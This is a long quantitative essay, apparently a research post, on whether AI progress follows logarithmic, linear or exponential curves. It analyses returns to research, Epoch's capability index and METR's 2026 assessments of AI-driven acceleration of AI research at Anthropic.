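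The cancellation also looks like a coincidence, since nothing obvious makes difficulty grow exactly as fast as resources. Logarithmic returns would remove the coincidence, because progress would then be linear whenever resources grew at any constant percentage rate. Chollet's model would therefore be persuasive if it produced logarithmic returns.

### Testing the simulation

To show that research gets exponentially harder, Chollet simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries. Each has an impact and a required effort, both drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another. Each has 100 points of effort and chooses the remaining discoveries that give the largest total impact within that limit. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher gained 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet describes this as an exponential decline.

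His assumptions imply a formula, though he doesn't give one. Suppose researchers take discoveries in order of impact per unit of effort, and stop when that ratio falls to ρ. As long as ρ is above 1, they have used about 10,000/(6ρ²) points of effort and gained about 10,000/(3ρ) points of impact. Eliminating ρ gives a total impact of 81.6√E after E points of effort, so total impact grows with the square root of effort.

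| Researcher | Chollet's simulation | Square-root law | Exponential through the first two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 801 | 816 | 801 |
| 2nd | 310 | 338 | 310 |
| 3rd | 246 | 260 | 120 |
| 10th | | 132 | 0.2 |

The square-root law comes within 10% of all three of Chollet's figures. Its predictions are slightly too high, probably because it counts fractions of a discovery. An exponential through the first two figures predicts less than half of the third. Nothing in the setup would produce an exponential that starts at the second researcher instead, although one could be fitted, as it can to any two figures.

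The law holds until researchers have spent a third of the 5,000 points of effort needed for the whole pool. By then, they have two-thirds of the impact. After that, the yield per unit of effort falls in a straight line to zero. Chollet is right that the number of discoveries and the effort per researcher affect only the scale of this pattern.

What happens to this field if total effort doubles every year?

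| Year | Total effort | Total impact | Gain during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 816 | |
| 1 | 200 | 1,155 | 338 |
| 2 | 400 | 1,633 | 478 |
| 3 | 800 | 2,309 | 676 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 3,266 | 957 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 4,514 | 1,248 |
| 6 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 486 |

Impact grows exponentially, doubling every two years, until the pool is nearly exhausted. Then progress stops within about a year. The field never has the long period of linear progress that Chollet set out to explain.

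The trouble is that he treats two different statements as equivalent. The first is that each discovery of a given impact takes a constant factor more effort than the last. If that factor is 2, one unit of impact takes 1 unit of effort, two take 3, three take 7 and four take 15, so impact grows logarithmically with effort and has no limit. The second is that each further unit of effort yields a constant factor less impact, so total impact has a limit, as in Zeno's breakthrough. Exponentially growing effort gives linear progress only in the first case, because in the second it just makes total impact approach its limit sooner.

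Logarithmic returns need a different pool of problems, such as Cotton-Barratt's, which has equally many in each order of magnitude of difficulty. Chollet chose evenly distributed values because he had no data, and he asked readers to treat the model as something from "a random blog". His conclusion that progress slows if resources stop growing holds under either a square root or a logarithm.

Chollet applied similar reasoning to an AI system that researches AI. In his model, the system's speed depends on its total knowledge, but the impact of successive discoveries shrinks by a constant factor, so both total knowledge and speed approach a limit. Each discovery then takes about as long as the last but adds less, and the rate of progress falls towards zero. He allows for an exponential phase at the start if many large discoveries are available. The eventual slowdown depends on the limit he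 builds into the model. If each discovery instead multiplied the system's speed by a constant factor, progress would accelerate whenever speed grew by a larger factor than impacts shrank.

Windows on Theory's *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017), a blog post responding to a later essay by Chollet, argues that discovery would also speed up if we simulated a larger and faster population of even average humans. This is partly consistent with Chollet's model, since extra researchers and faster ones both add effort, and he grants that progress could be faster than linear if resources grew fast enough.

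He also anticipates the objection that new paradigms keep refilling the pool. He answers by treating paradigm shifts as draws from a finite pool too, so that their number grows rapidly while their individual impact declines, and the supply of ordinary discoveries expands only linearly. But this is the same model one level up, so the same calculation applies. With exponential effort, the combined impact of the shifts would grow exponentially until the good ones ran out.

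### Chips: the same growth with 18 times the researchers

Better evidence that growing effort can sustain a steady pace comes from economics. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the product of the effective number of researchers and research productivity, the growth each researcher produces. It found that across industries, products and firms, research effort rose substantially while research productivity fell sharply.

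Their best-known case is Moore's law. Doubling the density of computer chips at the usual pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over about 45 years, research productivity fell by roughly 6% a year, which means the number of researchers had to double every 11 years to keep up the pace. This closely matches the second linear model, but it differs from Chollet's account in that the logarithm of chip density rose in a straight line, while density itself grew exponentially.

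Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* objects that the result depends on comparing the number of researchers with the growth rate of their output, and asks why that should be the benchmark. The question is fair, because productivity has risen enormously when measured in transistors added per researcher. A leading chip had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper against the singularity hypothesis. Bloom and colleagues' measure is still more useful for estimating how many researchers the next doubling will take.

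### Straight lines in early deep learning

In 2017 the researcher Sarah Constantin collected performance trends from several areas of AI. She first concluded that progress in image recognition was slowing, because accuracy on ImageNet was levelling off, but withdrew the claim after switching to the negative logarithm of the error rate. On that scale, ImageNet results from 2010 to 2016 rose roughly in a straight line, with a jump in 2012 when deep learning arrived.

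Chess engines also improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, apart from a jump in 2008 that Constantin attributes to hardware. For Go, she cites a graph by the policy researcher Miles Brundage in which exponentially more hardware gave AlphaGo at most linear gains in Elo. According to the Global Priorities Institute's summary, Thompson and colleagues (2022) similarly found that exponential improvements in hardware led to linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. These results are returns to compute, so they don't show how much research the improvements took.

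Constantin then added six more image-recognition benchmarks. On the logarithmic scale, performance on most of them rose over time, and some of the trends were clearly linear. The possible exception was MNIST, a test on handwritten digits. The best error rate there fell from about 0.75% in 1998 to 0.4% within five years, then took roughly another 15 years to fall to 0.21%. The error nearly halved in each period, so even on the logarithmic scale, progress slowed to about a third of its earlier pace. The test was nearly solved, and few researchers had much reason to keep working on it.

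Constantin expected more processors and data to keep producing steady gains, at least for a while, but did not expect progress to accelerate. She also saw no clear sign that deep learning was beating the existing trend in language tasks. The transformer appeared that same year and language became the centre of the field, though the linear trends on separate benchmarks had shown no sign of this shift.

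### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Single benchmarks saturate too quickly to track progress over many years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index that combines nearly 40 benchmarks, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same ones. Epoch sets the scale by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* analysed 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which set a new record when they appeared. Epoch fitted two connected straight lines to these records, and the fit was best with the bend at April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before the bend and by 15.5 afterwards, about 1.9 times as fast. The 90% interval for this speed-up is wide, from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the bend could lie anywhere between March 2023 and August 2024. Two lines fitted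 better than one in most resampled datasets, but Epoch didn't compare them with a smooth exponential.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) made that comparison by fitting eight curves, including linear, exponential and hyperbolic ones, to the earlier part of the data and measuring how well each predicted the next six months. Three of four measures had accelerated: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two straight lines described these best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the shape remains uncertain. The fourth measure, based on unusual programming tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, fitted a single straight line.

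Deep learning raised ImageNet results in one jump, after which they improved at about the same rate as before. Reasoning models brought both a jump and a faster rate of improvement. A linear model can describe that faster rate only if its slope is allowed to change, and it then needs an explanation of when and why the slope changes.

A later analysis by Epoch AI found that the record had risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024. The newest results are above that line. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026 and that GPT-6 Astra, released two months earlier, scored 169. Extending the line from GPT-5 at 14 points a year gives about 168 for November, so Fable 5.2 was roughly five months ahead, though Bogaart and colleagues note that this is a single data point.

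### What a straight line on the index means

The meaning of a straight line depends on how the index converts test results into points. For its mathematics index, Epoch assumes that a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ−b))), where a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The ECI uses the same kind of curve for whole benchmarks. Under this formula, the logarithm of the odds of success is a(θ − b), so it rises in a straight line when ability does.

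A steady rise in the ECI therefore means that models' odds of success on a given benchmark grow by a roughly constant factor each year. This regularity is close to the one Constantin found in log error and Elo, but it doesn't make capability itself linear. If Epoch published e^(ECI/10) instead, the data and the ranking would be the same, but 14 points a year would become fourfold growth every year. The index is better suited to testing whether progress has sped up than whether it is linear or exponential, and even that test requires points to be comparable at both ends of the scale.

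A single score also hides differences between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra has 166 points overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. At 14 points a year, the gap between the two subjects equals about five months of progress. This overall score is three points lower than in the November figures because Epoch re-estimates its scores as data and methods change.

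Most of the benchmarks cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models on similar tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that such trends greatly overstate performance on real research. He cites internal OpenAI data showing that the length of task that models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The index could therefore rise steadily while models improve more slowly at messier work.

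### How fast the inputs grew

Whether growing effort explains the straight line depends on how fast that effort grew, which no single series measures. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing power of newly added AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Measured in peak operations, the total installed stock grew 2.6-fold between mid-2025 and mid-2026, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on Epoch's estimates. At 14 ECI points a year, each doubling of the stock came with a gain of about 10 points.

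Training runs also grew quickly. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train in 2023 and Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 in 2025, about 24 times as many. But GPT-5, with perhaps an eighth of Grok 4's training compute, scored 150 points to Grok 4's 147. The compute used in one training run is a poor measure of research effort, which also includes experiments and the people who design them.

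In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. This revenue pays for more compute, though it isn't the same as research spending.

The simplest version of the model, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, doesn't fit this period. When the growth of new chip capacity slowed from sixfold to 2.5-fold a year, the ECI's growth should have slowed to about half its earlier pace, but that pace nearly doubled. Delays explain some of this, since developers use chips for years after they buy them. The timing suggests that the training methods behind reasoning models also increased the number of points gained per doubling. Returns may still be logarithmic between such changes in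 method, but a forecaster can't assume that a doubling will add the same number of points from one period to the next.

How long the inputs can keep growing matters as much as how fast they are growing now. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* describes a study that extended the trends in compute, power and data to 2030 and found that the likely bottlenecks were surmountable. If so, growing compute could support a steady pace for some years yet, but spending can't outgrow the economy indefinitely.

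### When AI systems supply the effort

The newest evidence covers a single company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks of examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

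Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research. The acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the pace from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. If so, some of the speed-up is a return to normal. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

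Progress can speed up without faster growth in training compute and still fit logarithmic returns, because work by AI systems is also research effort. Under logarithmic returns, the slope of progress equals the growth rate of effort, so if AI assistance doubles that growth rate, progress runs twice as fast, still in a straight line. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives an idea of how quickly this part of the effort can grow. The company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September. Spending isn't the same as useful work, though, and the agents completed only 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

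Linear progress depends on research effort growing at a rate that research results don't affect. This is roughly true when people do the research, because budgets and hiring set the rate. Once better models do part of the research, each improvement adds to the effort available for the next, so a constant growth rate is no longer a safe assumption.

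## Exponential progress: discoveries that speed up further discovery

Economists describe how progress depends on effort and on earlier progress with an idea production function. A common version is

dA/dt = cLA^p

Here A is progress so far, L is research effort and c is a constant. Earlier discoveries make later ones easier if the exponent p is positive and harder if it is negative. The equation comes from a 1995 growth model by Charles Jones, the economist who also developed the recipe model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI, with A as algorithmic efficiency.

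Suppose effort is constant, A starts at 1 and cL is 0.1, so A initially grows at a rate of 0.1 a year in every version. The table also includes a case where difficulty grows exponentially with A, so dA/dt = 0.1e^(1−A).

| Years | Exponential difficulty | p = 0 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 6.7 | 400 |
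| 20 | 2.1 | 3 | 7.4 | infinite |

Progress is logarithmic when difficulty grows exponentially, linear when p = 0, and exponential when p = 1, doubling every 6.9 years. When p = 1.5, the first doubling takes 5.9 years, the second 4.1 and the third 2.9. Each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into 20 years.

Discoveries can speed up later ones without making progress exponential. With p = 0.5, the yearly gain doubles over the 20 years, from 0.1 to 0.2, but A quadruples, so the percentage growth rate falls from 10% to 5%. With p = −1, progress follows a square-root curve, like the one that fitted Chollet's simulation.

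The equation with p = 1.5 must fail before year 20, because no real quantity becomes infinite. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) notes that frictions in finite systems usually slow this kind of growth long before then and bend it into an S-curve. The value of p also depends on the scale used to measure progress. Measuring the logarithm of efficiency instead of efficiency would change p = 1 to p = 0, even though the same discoveries happened on the same dates.

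### Where the feedback could come from

The most familiar way a discovery speeds up further discovery is by giving researchers better tools. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) treats microscopes, particle accelerators and AI as machines that take over research tasks from people. In machine learning, more efficient training methods are also tools, because a method that halves the compute for a training run lets researchers do twice as many runs on the same chips.

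A second source is recombination. In economist Martin Weitzman's 1998 model of recombinant growth, new ideas come from pairing old ones. Ten ideas make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, so the number of candidates grows roughly with the square of A. If researchers could try every pair each year and a fixed share succeeded, p would be 2. If they can try only a fixed number of pairs each year, with the same success rate, the pace is constant and p is 0. Weitzman concluded that the capacity to turn candidate ideas into usable ones ultimately limits growth.

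Recombination therefore gives strong feedback only if testing or choosing candidates also takes less effort. People may even get worse at choosing. Benjamin Jones describes a "burden of knowledge", in which each researcher knows a shrinking share of what humanity knows and so misses combinations across fields. An AI system trained on the literature of all the fields could find more of these combinations.

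AI research on AI adds a longer loop, in which better algorithms make models more capable and more capable models help find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues say that acceleration is self-sustaining if efficiency's percentage growth rate rises as efficiency rises, with human labour and compute held fixed. Full automation doesn't guarantee this, because each improvement may be so much harder to find than the last that growth doesn't accelerate. The same possibility is an objection to the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion.

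### The same curve from growing inputs

An exponential curve doesn't prove that feedback exists, because growing effort can produce the same curve. If p = 0, so that past discoveries don't help, and effort grows by 10% a year from the same start, progress is e^(0.1t), exactly the curve that constant effort gives with p = 1. The two curves differ only after effort stops growing in the field without feedback. If that happens in year 20, that field reaches 22 by year 40, compared with 55 for the field with feedback.

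Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute in AI, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly growth factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for more investment and 3 for better algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of that growth comes from hardware and investment, and would have happened even if algorithms had not improved.

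Growing inputs can also produce a sudden acceleration. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and that the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast. Suppose people supply 100 units of effort, growing by 4% a year, and AI supplies 1 unit, growing tenfold a year. Total effort rises by 13% in the first year, 83% in the second and more than fivefold in the third. The acceleration would be barely noticeable until AI labour was about as large as human labour. If developers got the extra AI labour just by buying more chips, this sharp acceleration would involve no feedback from research.

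*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also distinguishes fast progress from self-amplifying progress. In its simplest model, more productive research raises the pace without changing whether the self-improvement loop amplifies itself, and a loop can start amplifying itself before anyone can see the acceleration. Improvements that spread between organisations can make an industry self-amplifying even if no single company is, so measurements at one laboratory could understate the total feedback.

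### Returns to research

Returns to research, or r, is the number of times output doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling cumulative effort quadruples algorithmic efficiency. In the idea production function, when p is below 1, A eventually grows in proportion to cumulative effort raised to the power 1/(1 − p), so r = 1/(1 − p).

Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run. Effort L is then proportional to A, which raises the exponent in the equation from p to p + 1. Progress accelerates if this new exponent is greater than 1, which means that p is greater than 0 and r is greater than 1. AI labour therefore makes acceleration much easier to reach than constant human effort, which requires p to be above 1.

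The same result follows from counting doublings. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before, and twice as many AI researchers do the work, so it takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long. If the first doubling takes a year:

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 31 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 9.9 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
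| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 2.8 years |

Near r = 1, a small error in the estimate can change the forecast from an explosion to a slowdown, or the reverse, although the two forecasts differ only moderately over five doublings. The exponent may also change over time, so a field could accelerate for a few doublings and then slow down.

This version of r counts only efficiency. If better methods also make each AI researcher more capable, effort more than doubles with each doubling of efficiency, and progress could accelerate even if r is somewhat below 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) suggests that capability gains may matter more than efficiency gains, but they are harder to measure.

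### Estimates of r

When efficiency and effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Forethought estimated that the efficiency of language models was doubling about every six months, and used the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort. It found that efficiency was probably growing faster than the number of researchers, which implies that r is above 1. In that case, progress would probably accelerate even without new hardware if AI systems could do all the research.

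Cunningham and colleagues list several other estimates of how fast efficiency grows, and report that total staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year. The values of r below use staff as the measure of effort.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | r if effort doubles each year | r if effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest scale) | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (pretraining) | 1.6 | 1 |
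| 3.5-fold (all training methods) | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 4-fold (Forethought) | 2 | 1.3 |
| 10-fold (all training methods) | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Most of the r values in the table are above 1, but they are more uncertain than they look. One of Forethought's main inputs is Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency doubled every eight months, with a 95% interval from 5 to 14 months. If effort triples each year, that interval alone allows an r from 0.5 to 1.5. Staff counts are also a rough guide to research effort, because they include many people who do no research.

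Cunningham and colleagues also cite Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho's *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) and Forethought's report for the finding that p is below 1 in software and AI. This is compatible with an r above 1. If p is 0.2, for example, ideas get harder to find in Bloom and colleagues' sense, and steady growth requires more and more researchers. But r is then 1.25, so if the number of AI researchers grew with efficiency, there would be more than enough of them. The evidence that ideas are getting harder to find is therefore much stronger than the evidence that AI research couldn't accelerate itself.

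### Experiments need compute

A more serious problem with Forethought's estimate of r is that laboratories were also buying far more compute for experiments as their number of researchers grew. If that compute produced part of the progress, the estimate overstates the researchers' contribution. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10%.

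The size of the correction depends on labour's share of research effort. They cite another estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour therefore accounts for a third of research effort and experiments for the rest, eight times as much labour with the same compute would only double the effort, since 8^(1/3) = 2. If AI added labour but no experiments, r would then have to exceed 3 for progress to accelerate.

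Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If each doubling of efficiency doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments that can run on the same chips, total effort doubles and the threshold for r is 1 again. This holds if researchers can keep learning from models of a fixed capability, which need less compute every year, but not if they have to test ideas on models close to the largest in use, because the number of those tests depends on how many chips the laboratory has. Cunningham and colleagues say it's unclear whether the need for experimental compute grows with the size of training runs. They also report inconclusive results from a study that used changes in relative prices to estimate how easily labour can replace experimental compute.

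Some methods may help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of efficiency and training compute. With 100 units of training compute, better algorithms raise capability until efficiency reaches 100, and then have no further effect until training compute increases.

Training also takes time. If each generation of models needs a three-month run, there can't be more than four generations a year, however fast the researchers think. Forethought expects efficiency gains to shorten the runs, but a laboratory that uses a twofold gain to halve the length of a run can't also use it to train a better model.

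Benjamin Jones's model gives an upper limit on how much AI can speed up research when it can do only some of the tasks. Let γ be the share of tasks that AI does, and suppose it does them so well that they cost nothing. If no task can substitute for another, a laboratory with a fixed budget can speed up by a factor of at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 when AI does half the tasks and 10 when it does 90%. With moderately strong bottlenecks (θ = −1 in his equation), this limit is squared, giving 4 and 100. Automating the last few tasks therefore matters more than further improving AI at the tasks it already does well.

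### How strong was the loop in 2026?

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation of how close AI was to self-sustaining acceleration. They set r to 1, because efficiency and research effort had each roughly tripled every year. From Epoch AI's data, they estimated that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the ECI. The loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points are enough to double research effort, which requires each point to raise effort by about 15%.

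One estimate of the actual increase in effort compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Measured gains in engineers' productivity were close to zero at the start of that period, and in a later survey Anthropic's staff estimated their own gain at a factor of four. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, a 4.5-point improvement increases effort by about 50%, less than the required doubling.

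In the table below, a loop strength of 1 means self-sustaining acceleration. It varies the productivity gain over the 16 points and the value of r, and keeps their other assumptions.

| Productivity gain | Strength if r = 1 | Strength if r = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2-fold | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4-fold | 0.56 | 1.2 |

The first two gains are the low and high ends of the range in a METR survey of technical workers. The higher r corresponds to efficiency growing tenfold a year, the fastest estimate on the researchers' list. Combined with the fourfold gain, it puts the loop above the threshold. But the researchers consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, and people's output on their own tasks tends to rise more than a laboratory's total research output. The loop was therefore probably too weak to reach the threshold in this period, though the data don't rule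 out that it did.

The return per point also seems to be rising. They point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average over 16 points could understate the latest value. In a July note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

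In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam is more sceptical and thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' method gives a similar estimate, a loop about seven times too weak, when the productivity gain is 1.4 and r = 1.

Even a feedback loop above the threshold could speed up progress only briefly. Suppose training a model has two steps that use equal compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Once that step uses almost no compute, the whole run is about twice as efficient, and improving that step further barely helps. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results take few resources to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with new network designs. They also think the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms may accelerate before the broad ones that matter to the wider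 economy.

### AI systems at work on AI research

Direct evidence of AI systems improving training methods on their own is still modest. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contributors compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that a further 1% improvement took a person about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour, most of it spent on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a highly optimised version, and they made only small contributions.

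Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the low branches. It gives a large boost when people first use it on a problem and much less afterwards. To sustain the acceleration, each new model has to reach higher than the last. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more optimistic about how much remains in reach. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes his argument that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics in which models recently went from useless to superhuman, because both reward great persistence on easy targets that people have overlooked.

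Naam bases much of his scepticism on OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without help 86% of the time. If failures were independent, the models would complete ten such tasks in a row only 22% of the time. Through the first seven months of 2026, the models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about 15 minutes long. Extrapolating from benchmarks, Naam estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol would have the same success rate on tasks about four hours long. He acknowledges that the two sets of tasks aren't directly comparable, but a 16-fold gap is hard to explain by that alone.

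These numbers are strong evidence against fully autonomous research at that time, but weaker evidence against acceleration. A model that fails one short task in seven can still save a researcher hours a day if the failures are quick to spot. Models may also help with judgement, which many people expected to remain a human strength. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

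In its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic published an index showing that Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research in February and 26% in August, under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Naam notes that, in the same chart, Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work but completed none of it fully autonomously.

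Anthropic nevertheless found no sustained twofold speedup at that point. The two findings are compatible under Benjamin Jones's formula. If Claude did 26% of the tasks instantly and the rest stayed as they were, research would speed up by at most 1.35 times with strict bottlenecks and 1.8 times with moderate ones. For a larger speedup, Claude would also have to help with the tasks that people lead.

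### Anthropic's doubled pace

Newer estimates are higher. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and that for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. METR's November assessment of Anthropic put it at 1.9. Part of this increase is due to METR including models that Anthropic hadn't released. Outsiders who see only public models may therefore detect an acceleration months late. Mowshowitz adds that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

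Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect in informal polls, where users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. The Indian Express says this was double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and an individual's gain isn't a company's gain. If staff really were 12 times as productive and the company moved only twice as fast, something other than their labour would have to be limiting its speed.

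In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR looked for such constraints in algorithms, compute and data, and saw no sign of any that would stop further acceleration within 12 months. However, it had changed its mind about these constraints several times during the assessment and had little confidence in the conclusion. METR also thought it plausible that July's models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In a reply included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He said that AI was speeding up research by an amount that is hard to measure, and promised the company's own analysis within weeks.

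A doubled pace of progress may not sustain itself. Suppose that r is 1, p is 0, and both effort and efficiency triple every year. If AI tools double research effort once, and effort then goes on tripling every year, the growth rate of efficiency doubles at first. It falls to 1.4 times its original level after six months and 1.2 times after a year, because each further improvement takes more work. For the pace to stay nearly doubled for a year, effort must therefore keep growing faster than before. Lorica reports that factors other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025, which suggests that AI's contribution did grow during the year.

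That extra effort could come from better models or from using far more of them. In an OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) describes, the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from near zero in February to about $150 in June and roughly $600 in late August. Spending can't keep rising that steeply for long. If progress keeps accelerating after spending levels off, that will be much better evidence of feedback than anything available in 2026.

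## Measured efficiency gains: many small discoveries or a few large ones

Estimates of returns to research depend on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. Researchers measure efficiency by comparing how much compute different methods need to reach the same performance. If an old method needs 400 units of compute to reach a given score and a new one needs 100, the gain is fourfold.

Because gains normally multiply, a steady flow of equal-sized discoveries makes efficiency grow exponentially. Four discoveries a year that each multiply efficiency by 1.3 would raise it 2.9-fold in one year, 190-fold in five and about 36,000-fold in ten. But a few large discoveries can produce the same total. The best-known estimate for language models is a 22,000-fold gain, which would take 38 discoveries of 1.3-fold each or two of about 150-fold each. Two large discoveries would normally show up as two jumps,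 so a smooth curve seems to be evidence for many small ones. Rising compute weakens that inference, because it can spread the effect of one discovery over many years.

### Image classification, 2012 to 2019

Hernandez and Brown (2020) reported the 44-fold gain in image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They trained networks newer than AlexNet, mostly from public code, and counted the operations each one needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of pictures.

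| Network | Year | Gain over AlexNet | Gain over previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 11 | 2.6 |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 21 | 1.9 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 25 | 1.2 |
| EfficientNet | 2019 | 44 | 1.8 |

Efficiency doubled every 16 months on average, but the steps were uneven. GoogLeNet alone accounted for 39% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, and no other network that Hernandez and Brown tested set an efficiency record until 2017. They attribute the overall gain mainly to five ideas: leaving out many of a network's possible connections, rescaling signals during training, adding shortcuts past layers, searching automatically for designs, and matching the network's size to the task. They ran only a few experiments to separate the effects of these ideas, so the attribution is partly a judgement.

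Small choices in the method affect the measured gains about as much as some of the discoveries do. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Smoothing the schedule that controls how fast a network learns often raised the measured efficiency of later networks two- to fourfold.

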